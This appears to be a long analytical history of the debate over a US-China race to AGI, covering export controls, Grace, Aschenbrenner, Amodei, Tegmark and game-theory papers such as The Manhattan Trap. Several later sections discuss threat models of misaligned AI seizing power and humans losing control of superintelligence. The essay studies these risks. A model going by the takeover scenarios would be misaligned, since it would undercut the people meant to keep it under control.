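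The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical history from 2025, criticizes how the focus of compute controls narrowed to China in 2021 and 2022. Researchers had first become interested in these controls as a way to stop anyone from misusing advanced AI. An agreement between the US and China might also have relied on limits on chips, but a country that has lost its foreign supply has good reason to build one that outsiders can't easily monitor or cut off.

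Jacob Davis took the criticism further in a 2023 article in the socialist magazine Jacobin, "Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China". Longtermists believe that improving the distant future is one of the most important moral priorities, and many work on AI risk for that reason. Davis followed the careers of Matheny, Khan and others from longtermist institutions to the White House and concluded that longtermists had strongly influenced the chip rules since at least 2019. He wrongly dated the commission's final report to 2019 instead of 2021, and he also treated Schmidt as part of the movement.

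Members of the effective altruism movement, which overlaps heavily with longtermism and has supplied much of the AI safety community's money and staff, disputed this last point in particular. They argued that worrying about extinction does not make somebody a longtermist. Schmidt had spoken about extinction risk, but he seemed to see AI much as an earlier generation saw the atomic bomb, as a dangerous technology that America should have first. Others found this defence too convenient. They replied that organisations that began with longtermist ideas had become leading competitors in AI, and that it was fair to judge a movement by what its members and allies did. Even some who defended Schmidt's independence thought Davis had a much stronger case about Matheny.

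The argument resumed in late 2024, after a congressional commission proposed a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, and people disagreed even about what the community had believed. Some recalled that wanting to beat China was the mainstream position just before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Others remembered a strong consensus against arms races and credited CSET with debunking hawkish claims. One explanation was that the people who wanted to beat China mainly worked in Washington, where it was hard to get others to listen if you thought AI would be enormously powerful but saw no urgency about China. These are all recollections, some second-hand, so they are weak evidence of how many people held each view.

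They also disagreed about values. One participant thought that pushing for a race was wrong even if there was only a 5% chance that alignment would be difficult. Another answered that many people in AI policy considered an AI with the Chinese government's values about as bad as a misaligned one, so for them a 5% risk of misalignment could be worth taking to avoid a larger risk of a Chinese victory. The first replied that China's values presumably include people existing and having mostly good lives.

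Dario Amodei's position changed over these years. In 2017, when he worked at OpenAI, he warned that a US-China race could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". The Cairo Review contrasts this warning with his later support for export controls and an American lead.

### Grace's case for slowing down

By 2022, many people who feared AI had concluded that slowing it down was hopeless. The writer Scott Alexander explained why in an essay that August. "The biggest problem is China", he wrote, because American regulations would not apply there. If careful American companies slowed down, less careful ones or China might build superintelligence instead. An agreement with China sounded very hard to him, but when policy researchers asked whether it was harder than solving alignment, he conceded that they had a point.

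Katja Grace, who founded the group AI Impacts and later led the 2023 survey of AI experts, challenged this pessimism in "Let's think about slowing down AI" (December 2022). She thought that people in AI safety had dismissed slowing AI down before examining the idea properly. She pointed out that societies often hold back technologies that somebody would profit from, such as human cloning, nuclear power and certain genetic experiments, which researchers themselves agreed to suspend in the 1970s. These cases show that restraint is possible, but they are easier than AI because a country that declines to clone people does not expect a rival to gain military dominance by doing so.

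Her more original argument was about game theory. People who call AI an arms race often have in mind the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Grace pointed out that whether AI fits this model depends on the payoffs. If any superintelligence built soon would kill everyone, winning brings no benefit and neither side has a reason to race. In less extreme cases, the best choice depends on how much danger each additional racer adds, how bad it is to come second and how others respond.

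An example with made-up numbers shows how the game can change. Suppose that the chance of disaster is 5% if neither country hurries, 30% if one does and 60% if both do. A country that hurries alone always wins, and otherwise each has an even chance. A country values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0. Its expected payoffs then depend on what it thinks a rival's safe win is worth:

| What happens | Rival's win worth 0.5 | Rival's win worth 0.1 |
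|---|---|---|
| Neither country hurries | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| It hurries and the rival doesn't | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| The rival hurries and it doesn't | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Both hurry | 0.30 | 0.22 |

The risks are the same in both columns. When a rival's win is worth 0.5, the country does better by holding back whatever the rival does. If the rival is racing, joining in gives the country an even chance of winning, but the extra danger outweighs the benefit of that chance. When a rival's win is worth only 0.1, the country does better by racing whatever the rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

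This is a strong answer to the claim that a race leaves a country no choice, but it is less convincing to someone who thinks that a Chinese victory would be almost as bad as extinction, or that hurrying adds little danger. A country that stops alone may also be choosing the better of two bad outcomes, since the rival's decision to hurry still leaves a 30% chance of disaster in the first column.

Grace took the argument to a wider audience in "AI is not an arms race", published in TIME in May 2023. She compared AI developers to people standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore that all of them could reach by walking carefully. One of them considers sprinting because somebody else might sprint first, and less carefully. But if the ice breaks, everybody falls in. She also noted that the players might misjudge the game they are in, so telling them about the danger would help. Talking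 about AI risk could in this way make a race less likely, whereas Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had worried that it might encourage one.

### The pause letter and the question of China

The idea of slowing down reached the public in March 2023, between Grace's two essays, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. If the laboratories would not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They blamed an "out-of-control race" among laboratories and did not mention China.

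Critics of the pause did raise competition with China. Schmidt opposed it because, he said, "it will simply benefit China". The objection has some merit, since the United States could not enforce a pause on Chinese companies, and the letter did not explain how anyone would verify one.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that AI development was a "suicide race" that everybody would lose if anybody's AI went out of control. He also thought the Chinese Communist Party had its own reasons to fear a technology it could not control. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought the letter asked for too little, refused to treat the problem as a conflict between national interests.

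Another, more practical answer was that China was too far behind for a six-month pause to matter much. Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding made a related case in Foreign Affairs in June 2023, though they were defending regulation rather than a pause. They argued that Chinese language models lagged well behind American ones and relied heavily on American research and chips. The Chinese government was also constraining its own developers, and in April had proposed requiring companies to pass a security assessment before releasing generative AI to the public. Those rules were largely about political content, and the final version was milder, but they suggested that the government was willing to slow its companies down.

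The argument from China's lag was sound for a short pause in 2023, but it gets weaker as the pause gets longer or the gap gets smaller. It fails for a permanent halt, which would need China's agreement however far behind China was. In the end, no leading laboratory paused.

### Chinese scientists and the Bletchley summit

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. So did several scientists in China, including Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In July, Zeng and Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, briefed the United Nations Security Council on AI.

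These signatures were evidence against the idea that only Westerners worried about losing control of AI. They were weaker evidence of what the Chinese government would do, because the scientists did not speak for it and signing the statement did not commit anyone to slowing down.

In November, Britain held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Some British politicians objected to inviting China, but the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, argued that a serious AI strategy had to try to include all the leading AI powers. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, and joined the United States, the European Union and other governments in signing a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

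Two weeks earlier, the United States had tightened its chip controls to cover chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first set. Wu told the summit that all countries, whatever their size, had an equal right to develop and use AI. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, not including China, joined leading AI companies in backing a plan for governments to help test new models before release.

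## 2024 to early 2025: the case for keeping the United States ahead

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays about the approach of AGI. It gave one of the fullest arguments that an American lead would make AI safer, and it reached people far outside the AI safety community, including Ivanka Trump, who shared it on social media. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* recounts that OpenAI had recently fired Aschenbrenner and that he launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the essays. He therefore stood to gain if investors believed his forecasts.

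### The premises

The case for an American lead, as Aschenbrenner and others made it, has five main premises:

1. AGI may come soon (a forecast).
2. It may then improve itself quickly (a forecast).
3. Whoever has it first may gain a decisive strategic advantage (a claim about power).
4. An authoritarian winner would be worse than a democratic one (a claim about power).
5. A large lead would give the leader time to spend on safety (a claim about safety).

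The claims about power can be reason enough to hurry for people who don't worry about misalignment, but those who do worry also need the claim about safety, because hurrying would otherwise add to the danger they fear.

Aschenbrenner thought AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". Dario Amodei made a similar forecast in *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a spring 2025 interview at the Council on Foreign Relations. He was 70 or 80% confident that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields within about two to four years. Once AI can do the work of AI researchers, a developer can run many copies of it at once. Aschenbrenner expected this to produce vastly superhuman AI about a year after AGI, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum.

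Aschenbrenner made the geopolitical argument in a chapter called *The Free World Must Prevail*. His example of a decisive advantage was the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. At that speed, a two-year lead would equal at least 20 years of ordinary progress, about the lead the coalition had.

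He thought such a lead could overcome even nuclear weapons. Better sensors might find submarines, tiny drones might sabotage missiles and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors. This is the most speculative step in the argument. The coalition fought with weapons it had already built and trained with, whereas a country two years ahead in AI would still have to manufacture whatever its AI designed. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker has to destroy nearly all of its warheads and be confident beforehand that it will succeed.

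Past dictators had to fear coups and uprisings. Aschenbrenner argued that a dictatorship with superintelligence might never end, because it could command millions of robotic police who never disobeyed and use AI to check every citizen for dissent.

He also had to show that China could compete, since otherwise the United States could win without hurrying. He admitted that Chinese models were then no better than those of second-tier American laboratories. But he estimated that Nvidia's AI chips performed only two to three times better for the money than Huawei's, and China had added roughly as much electricity capacity in ten years as the entire United States had. He also thought American laboratories were so badly guarded that China could steal their algorithms. He was predicting what China would do "if and when" its leaders took AGI seriously, and did not claim that they already did.

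### What the advocates wanted

Aschenbrenner wanted American laboratories to protect their secrets far better, because he expected the key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months. He wanted the largest data centres built in the United States rather than in dictatorships that offered funding. He also thought AI companies had a duty to work with the armed forces and intelligence agencies.

He didn't think an early treaty with China would hold. He thought arms control worked in the 1980s because each side kept thousands of nuclear weapons, so a country that cheated by building more would gain little. A country that cheated on an AI treaty could gain a decisive advantage if a lead of a few months was enough. He wanted to offer China a deal only once it was clear that the United States would win. America would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence,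 and China would accept safety rules and limits on the technology's spread.

In October 2024, Amodei proposed an "entente strategy" in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about the good that AI could do, such as curing diseases. He suggested that a coalition of democracies should secure its supply chain, scale up AI quickly and keep chips and chip-making machines from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority, and offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its plan to promote democracy. Eventually, even its worst adversaries would be better off giving up the contest. He hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when liberal democracy seemed to have won.

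Amodei called this his "current guess". He based it on the fear that autocracies would overpower democracies and use AI to abuse their own people. He did not argue in this passage that a lead would give researchers more time to work on alignment.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went further in November 2024. The first key recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies and a Pentagon "DX rating" for AI equipment, which requires suppliers to fill those orders before others. All 12 commissioners, from both parties, voted for the report.

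The recommendation didn't mention safety. It also defined AGI in two incompatible ways, as AI "as good as or better than" people and as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, but a journalist who went through the report's nearly 800 pages found no evidence for this. He also found signs that the commissioners didn't know the subject well, such as several references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. The commissioners repeated the claims about power but dropped the claim about safety, so their proposal makes a much weaker case than Aschenbrenner's to anybody worried about losing control of AI.

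### DeepSeek's R1

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering. It performed about as well as o1, which OpenAI had released in preview four months earlier. Nvidia's share price fell about 17%, and people in Washington spoke of another Sputnik moment.

Commentators soon cited the release as evidence for opposite policies. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) described it as a sign that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by forcing its engineers to use chips more efficiently. A day later, the Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) called that kind of interpretation shortsighted. Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, told a Senate hearing that he favoured stronger controls and tariffs,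 according to Maginative's *Anthropic's CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls*.

The most detailed defence of the controls came from Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He estimated that better algorithms cut the cost of reaching a given level of capability about fourfold each year. DeepSeek had built R1 on an earlier model, V3, which he thought was weaker than the best American models by an amount equivalent to about a twofold difference in training cost. V3 should therefore have cost about eight times less than American models trained a year earlier, even if DeepSeek had discovered nothing unusual. DeepSeek reported spending $6 million on training V3, and Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so V3 was roughly on trend.

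He added that efficiency makes chips more valuable, because developers spend the savings on training better models, and whoever has more chips still gets the better model. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth around $1 billion. A country might smuggle that many, but Amodei expected that building AI smarter than almost all people, most likely in 2026 or 2027, would take millions. If China could get them, the world would be "bipolar" and China might take the lead by directing more of its talent and industry to military uses. If it could not, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time, and they might make their lead last. He asked the government to enforce the export controls well and to ban Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip that the company could still sell to China.

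R1 was a poor test of the controls. DeepSeek's reported stock included H20s and H800s, and Nvidia could sell H800s to China until October 2023, so the company may have bought much of its computing power legally. R1 also doesn't show that the controls were helping China, because we would need to know how Chinese companies would have done with free access to chips. Amodei had a commercial interest in the controls, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, but his argument that more chips produce better models at any level of efficiency is sound.

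The release did make it much harder to believe that China was out of the contest. Amodei said in the spring that a Chinese company had gone "toe to toe" with the American leaders for the first time, and that this worried him. He estimated that V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older, a much smaller gap than the two years Aschenbrenner had called a healthy lead.

### When would a leader spend its lead?

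Aschenbrenner thought the leading country might need to delay for six months during an "intelligence explosion", a period of very fast recursive self-improvement, to make sure its AI was safe. A country with a two-year lead could do this and still be 18 months ahead, but he expected a country with a two-month lead to race instead, because the delay would leave it four months behind. A lead of seven to ten months would cover one such delay, with one to four months left over.

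So a larger lead gives a country more room, all else equal, but it's much less clear that the country would use that room.

The American lead is held by competing companies. Amodei expected several of them to have the chips needed for very powerful AI. If the best company is a year ahead of China but only two months ahead of its nearest American competitor, it can't stop for six months without falling behind that competitor. The companies can use the national lead for safety work only if the government makes them all slow down or they agree to do so together.

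The leader would also have to know that it was ahead. Aschenbrenner expected China to steal secrets and mobilise quickly, and an American president who believed this could never be sure that the United States would stay ahead if it delayed. In the late 1950s, many Americans had wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles.

There is a deeper tension between the premises. If a few months can decide who dominates the world, the leader has a great deal to lose by giving them up, and will be most reluctant to do so during the intelligence explosion, when Aschenbrenner most wanted it to have that option. If a few months matter less than that, the leader loses less by delaying but also has less reason to race.

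Anthropic has given one real example of a developer giving up a commercial advantage for the sake of caution. Amodei said the company held back its first Claude model for roughly six months in 2022 because it wasn't sure the model was safe and didn't want to start a race. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. The example is limited because Anthropic delayed only the release and not its research, and the delay did little to slow other developers.

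Aschenbrenner did not say what evidence should make the United States stop, or who would decide. Anthropic's "responsible scaling policy" came closer to a rule. It required the company to add stronger security and safeguards when a model reached certain dangerous capabilities, such as helping an unskilled person make a biological weapon. But the policy applied only to Anthropic, and its thresholds did not depend on how far ahead the United States was.

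Theft could wipe out the lead. Aschenbrenner thought that American algorithms might soon give as much of an advantage as having ten times as many chips. If algorithms improve fourfold a year, as Amodei estimated, a rival would need about 20 months to close a tenfold gap on its own, but a spy could close it in a day. Amodei said that some secrets worth $100 million were only a few lines of code, and that thieves might already be stealing such secrets.

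Stealing the finished model would be worse still. Suppose the leader is a year ahead and pauses for six months, but a rival steals a copy of its model in the first month. The rival then has five months to improve the model while the leader is still paused. Zach Stein-Perlman, who shared Amodei's essay on the forum LessWrong under the title *Dario Amodei On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, objected that China and several others would by default be able to steal the first such models almost immediately, though he said they might not have enough chips to run them on a competitive scale. A lead in chips is therefore a more reliable safety margin than a lead in models, which helps explain why people who wanted a lead for safety's sake cared so much about export controls.

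A rival that is falling behind might also attack rather than wait for the leader to offer a deal. Aschenbrenner expected China to negotiate once it knew it would lose, but he also warned that the incentives to strike first would be "tremendous". *The Manhattan Trap*, a later paper, used this kind of problem to argue against racing in general. Aschenbrenner's precedent for a deal was the United States' use of its nuclear lead to build a system against proliferation. But America's monopoly on the bomb lasted only four years and brought no agreement with the Soviet Union. The main treaty against proliferation came in 1968, when the Soviet Union had a large arsenal of its own and helped negotiate the treaty.

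### Tegmark's reply to the entente plan

Max Tegmark, who had defended the pause letter in 2023, thought that no lead would be long enough. *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024) answered Amodei's entente proposal within days. In it, he again called the contest a "suicide race", because he expected people to learn how to build AGI before they learned how to control it. He complained that most alignment work trained models not to say bad things, rather than not to want bad things. He also thought the entente would virtually guarantee that China raced too, and that both sides would cut corners.

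Tegmark wanted governments to promote "tool AI", which he defined as controllable AI that helps people achieve particular goals. Developers would have to prove that a system was safe before releasing it, as drug companies do. For the most dangerous systems, the rules would also cover development. He wanted numerical guarantees like those for jet engines, whose chance of failure must be below 0.0001% per hour. Each country would adopt such rules to protect itself. The United States and China could later harmonise them and press other countries to follow.

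Readers who agreed with his criticism of the entente often disliked this alternative. One objected that Tegmark had defined tool AI as whatever is controllable, so he was in effect only advising people to build AI safely. Others pointed out that a harmless assistant could help someone build a harmful system, and that it was hard to say whether existing reasoning models would count as tool AI. Tegmark replied that reasonable standards would ban fully unrestricted assistants and allow more limited ones.

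Tegmark also challenged his opponents to publish a plan for controlling AGI. One reader proposed training models on examples of human values before they became capable enough to deceive anyone. Tegmark answered that the plan contained no proofs or numerical limits on the risk, but the reader thought several imperfect safeguards might be enough. Others believed that a developer could build and test AGI in a sealed laboratory. If so, building it first would not be suicidal, and the tests might produce the evidence governments needed to agree on a treaty.

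Much of the disagreement is about whether governments would believe they could control AGI. Tegmark expected them to restrain it out of self-interest, and they would if they shared his view that nobody could control it. A government that thought it could control AGI would see its interest differently. His claim that China would almost certainly follow the United States into a race was also stronger than his evidence, although the fear is reasonable.

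In the CFR interview, Amodei agreed that AI acting against human interests could threaten everyone. He supported talks with China and thought a narrow agreement on this might be possible, especially if strong evidence of the danger appeared. But he found it hard to imagine either side slowing down significantly, given AI's economic and military value.

### Would Chinese control be worse?

One reader of Tegmark's post suggested that the two sides might agree about dictatorship and disagree about control. The reader wrote the point as a formula:

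P(lasting authoritarianism) = P(lasting authoritarianism, if people keep control of AI) × P(people keep control of AI).

The character of the government that builds the AI matters a great deal if people will probably keep control of it, but hardly at all if they will probably lose control.

Even then, comparing the two governments doesn't settle whether the United States should hurry. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance of losing control of AI if the United States takes its time. If people keep control, a Chinese victory has a 50% chance of leading to lasting dictatorship and an American victory has a 10% chance. Hurrying raises the American chance of winning from 70% to 80%. If lasting dictatorship is as bad as losing control, hurrying is worthwhile only if it adds less than about four percentage points to the chance of losing control. If dictatorship is half as bad,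 the limit is about two points. The decision depends on how much hurrying changes the odds, which people who compare the two governments often leave out.

The argument for preferring American control starts with the Chinese government's record. Aschenbrenner cited the detention of a million Uyghurs, the suppression of Hong Kong, mass surveillance and censorship. His better argument was that he didn't know what the right values were, so he wanted to preserve the competition and experiment through which societies discover their mistakes. Elections and courts can remove a bad American government, but the Communist Party gives Chinese citizens no legal way to remove it.

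People in the forum debates also asked which country was more likely to build an aligned superintelligence. One commenter doubted that China had many counterparts to the American laboratories' safety policies, to independent testing groups such as METR, or to employees who had resigned in protest. An American engineer who discovers a dangerous model can tell the press, while China has punished people who spoke publicly about real problems.

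Others thought this picture was out of date. Concordia AI, a group that studies AI safety in China, reported in May 2024 that Chinese researchers had published nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous six months. It identified 11 main research groups, whose work included tests for power-seeking and self-awareness in language models. But much of the Chinese industry's safety work still focused on content and data security.

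One counterargument is that the Chinese Communist Party's obsession with power might make it more careful with AI, even though that obsession is also what makes the prospect of it controlling a superintelligence so frightening. The party tolerates no rival, so it has a strong reason to stop an AI it can't control, and it already watches its companies closely. But this depends on officials reporting bad news to their superiors, and authoritarian governments are often poor at getting them to do that.

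Critics also questioned what "American control" would mean. They argued that whoever held the White House, or ran the winning company, would have the same powers Aschenbrenner feared in a dictator's hands, including the power to spy on opponents and command obedient robots. American leaders have to seek power to reach office, and the checks on them depend partly on soldiers and officials being able to refuse orders, which obedient robots would not do. Amodei accepted that even if democracies won the international contest, the struggle between democracy and autocracy would continue inside each country. People outside the United States sometimes said that its wars and sanctions gave them little reason to trust it with unlimited power.

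There is a good case for preferring American control of AI if AI is controllable and American institutions survive its arrival. The case is much weaker if a few people could use AI to escape the control of those institutions. Nobody had explained in detail how to prevent this. The evidence in the forum debates was too thin to show which country was more likely to lose control of AI.

### A divided community

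Some people thought the way the AI safety community talked was itself making a race more likely. In August 2023, an AI safety researcher wrote to the Center for AI Safety to complain about its newsletter, which had described the US and China as "competing for access to these chips for years". He pointed out that companies were doing most of the competing, and that Google cared more about Microsoft's chip supply than about the Chinese company Alibaba's. The newsletter had also listed smuggling, purchases of chips just below the legal limit and investment in domestic factories as efforts by "China", as though smugglers, companies and the government were following one plan. He feared that such language made people think in terms of us and them, and overlook outcomes good for both countries.

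Others replied that a company's nationality did matter, because companies pay taxes where they are based and obey local laws, and a government can take them over in an emergency. Governments had also shaped the chip industry from the start, through military contracts, subsidies and export controls. Both points are right, so it makes sense to ask which country's companies are ahead, as long as one remembers that neither government was directing most of the work.

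After the commission's proposal in November 2024, one member of the Effective Altruism Forum reported crying all day and blamed the community for helping Aschenbrenner develop and spread his ideas. Others rejected responsibility for his conclusions. A critic thought the result was predictable because the movement had spent years telling people that superintelligence was imminent and immensely powerful, and some of them had naturally decided to build it first. A defender asked whether safety researchers should have lied about what they expected. Another forum member thought that, leaving aside the risks from AI, the government should pursue AGI as soon as it recognised that AGI was possible.

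In 2025, Tegmark divided the community into people who wanted to race to superintelligence "safely" and people who did not want to race at all. A forum member who shared his post in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* concluded "with dismay" that most of the money, power and influence in effective altruism was on the racing side, and so no longer really identified with the movement. That was one committed opponent's impression, and nobody had counted. Many people would also have been hard to place in either group. One reader had asked Tegmark what he would do if China's leaders plainly wanted AGI as fast as possible and refused to cooperate. The reader wanted the United States to first make a serious attempt at a verifiable agreement. If that failed, the reader saw only two options, to adopt something like the entente plan or to hope that China would change course as it got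 closer to AGI.

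## 2025 and 2026: the case that racing defeats its own purpose

Tegmark's reply to the advocates of an American lead persuades only people who think nobody could control a superintelligence. Later critics tried to persuade everyone else. They accepted the advocates' beliefs about the power of superintelligence and argued that these are good reasons not to race.

### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) set out this argument a few weeks after the congressional commission proposed its "Manhattan Project" for AGI. The paper starts from two assumptions that the case for racing needs. One is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive strategic advantage. The other is that governments are rational, understand what superintelligence could do and care above all about their own survival. If the first assumption were false, a country could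 tolerate coming second, and if the other were false, there might be no rival to beat.

The advantage would have to arrive suddenly to be decisive, because a rival could keep up with gradual gains. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, or the loser could still threaten to destroy American cities.

Now suppose that the United States starts such a project. A rational and well-informed Chinese government would expect to end up at America's mercy, so it would have a reason to attack first. It might hope to keep the war small by using cyberattacks, conventional strikes on data centres and chip factories, or even tactical nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman consider three conditions under which the United States could avoid this danger:

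- China doesn't realise what superintelligence could do. But then China isn't racing, and the United States has no reason to race either.
- The United States hides the project. It would have to conceal huge data centres, their electricity use and the movements of its researchers. Even the original Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.
- China thinks it can win and prefers racing to fighting. This requires a close race, which leaves the United States no lead to spend on safety.

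The last point is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner, whose plan depended on a lead of about two years. A lead that large would give China a strong reason to attack before it was too late. China could also eliminate the lead by stealing American models through spying, and if that failed, it would have more reason to use force.

The second danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is in general, but they argue that it is both worse and more likely if the assumption of a decisive advantage is true. Losing control of an AI that could defeat every army would be more dangerous than losing control of a weaker one. And if capabilities increase suddenly, researchers have little time to check whether safety methods that worked on weaker systems still work.

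The third danger is that whoever controlled such an AI in the United States could escape democratic checks, as other critics of Aschenbrenner also argued. To guard against this, the AI would have to refuse illegal orders, but a hurried and secret project leaves little time to work out which principles should override its operators' instructions. Katzke and Futerman agree that American dominance would be preferable to Chinese dominance if the United States stayed a democracy, but they doubt that it would.

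They conclude that superintelligence creates a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. In their example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

With these numbers, verification doesn't have to be very good. If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%.

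But that low figure depends on the 10. Katzke and Futerman say that a "non-negligible" chance of war, loss of control or political collapse is enough to make both countries prefer mutual restraint. That doesn't follow, since a government might accept a 5% risk for a prize it valued highly. In one of their own examples, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of its AI, but it also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States doesn't. If it considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, it will build despite understanding the danger. An agreement would change that decision only if it lowered the 20% chance.

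The argument also does not apply to much of American policy. As Katzke and Futerman point out, a country can seek a general lead in technology without trying to be first to superintelligence.

### More dangers and a smaller prize

*Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (July 2025), extended the argument by describing more ways a race could end badly and questioning whether the winner would gain as much as advocates of racing thought.

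They list five routes to a catastrophe, which they define as something at least as bad as 100 million deaths. Misaligned AI could seize power, people could misuse AI that obeys them, or a country could start a preventive war. Repeated disruptions could also wear societies down until they collapse, and competition could lead people to gradually hand over power to AI. Solving alignment removes only the first of these, yet the advocates mostly wanted to use the American lead for alignment research. Reducing the other dangers takes measures like diplomacy and legislation, which better AI can't speed up very much.

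A race would hurt alignment research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that researchers learn more from more capable models and can use them as assistants, which is the best safety argument for speed. But if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next replaces it. Tests for dangerous capabilities are also of little use unless somebody is willing to stop when the results are bad.

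Whether leading in AI gives a country a decisive advantage may depend on how far ahead it is. A country whose AI had reached "level 30" might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Rivals can stay close by stealing models, training their own models on the leader's outputs or sabotaging the leader's work. An intelligence explosion might still open a wide gap, but that is also when developers are most likely to lose control of their AI, which would leave the leading country with no advantage.

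Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show the effect of each step on the payoffs:

| | Neither races | Races alone | Holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The advocates' view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After adding the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After questioning the prize | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma and the last is a trust dilemma. The payoffs are meant to show an order, not exact values.

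The result depends heavily on the last step. In the third row, a country gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but racing still protects it if its rival races. So racing is never the worse choice until they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, on the grounds that cooperation and perhaps deterrence could reduce the dangers. That is plausible, but it depends on what governments can achieve together. With the last row's numbers, a country should hold back if it is at least 33% confident that its rival will. If mutual restraint were worth 3.5, the country would need to be at least 67% confident.

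Also lowering the payoff for racing alone could have made the case stronger, since a lone racer can lose control of its AI too.

They don't say whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race. They think such certainty is unrealistic, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race.

### From a feared shift in power to nuclear war

In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues grouped the dangers into losing the race, starting a war and losing control of AI. They explained in more detail how a war might start, which matters because few governments would knowingly choose a nuclear war.

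Governments have started preventive wars when they feared that a rival was about to overtake them for good. AI makes that fear harder to check, because a country can't count its rival's AI capabilities the way it counts missiles and planes, and the tests that measure them are often misleading. Two governments could therefore disagree about who was ahead, and both could expect to win a war. For example, one might not know that the other had already broken into its military computers.

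A government might also fear that its rival's AI could soon find its submarines and mobile missile launchers. It could respond by preparing to fire at the first sign of an attack, or by automating part of the decision to launch. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent, and Rendall and colleagues think automation might appeal to a country that was falling behind. A crisis over something else, such as Taiwan, would then be much more dangerous, because each side would have less time to check whether a warning was real.

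This route seems more likely than a deliberate strike on a data centre, because it requires only fear, poor information and a crisis, rather than a decision to start a nuclear war over AI.

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that the fear would be justified. He argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, that nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and 2% of China's, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade.

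Fearon doubts that superintelligence could overcome this, because an attacker could never rehearse a disarming strike at full scale and the defender would have many ways to respond. The defender could disconnect its command systems from outside networks or choose its plans at random. Even if the attacker had a perfect missile defence, the defender could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities, as criminals smuggle drugs.

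Fearon concludes that getting to AGI first probably wouldn't bring a military advantage that could justify an arms race or a preventive attack. He worries more that AI will help small groups obtain biological and chemical weapons.

If he is right, the danger of a preventive war is smaller, but the main reason to race is also weaker. This fits Katzke and Futerman's argument that the prize and the danger rise and fall together. It doesn't settle the question of loss of control, on which Fearon says he has no considered view.

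Rendall and colleagues reply that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make a government quick to fire. Karl Mueller makes a similar point in another chapter of the RAND collection, and Fearon himself warns that efforts to restore a weakened deterrent could be dangerous. Rendall and colleagues also reject Fearon's doubts about trying to define superintelligence. They point out that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, but biological warfare turned out to be a real danger.

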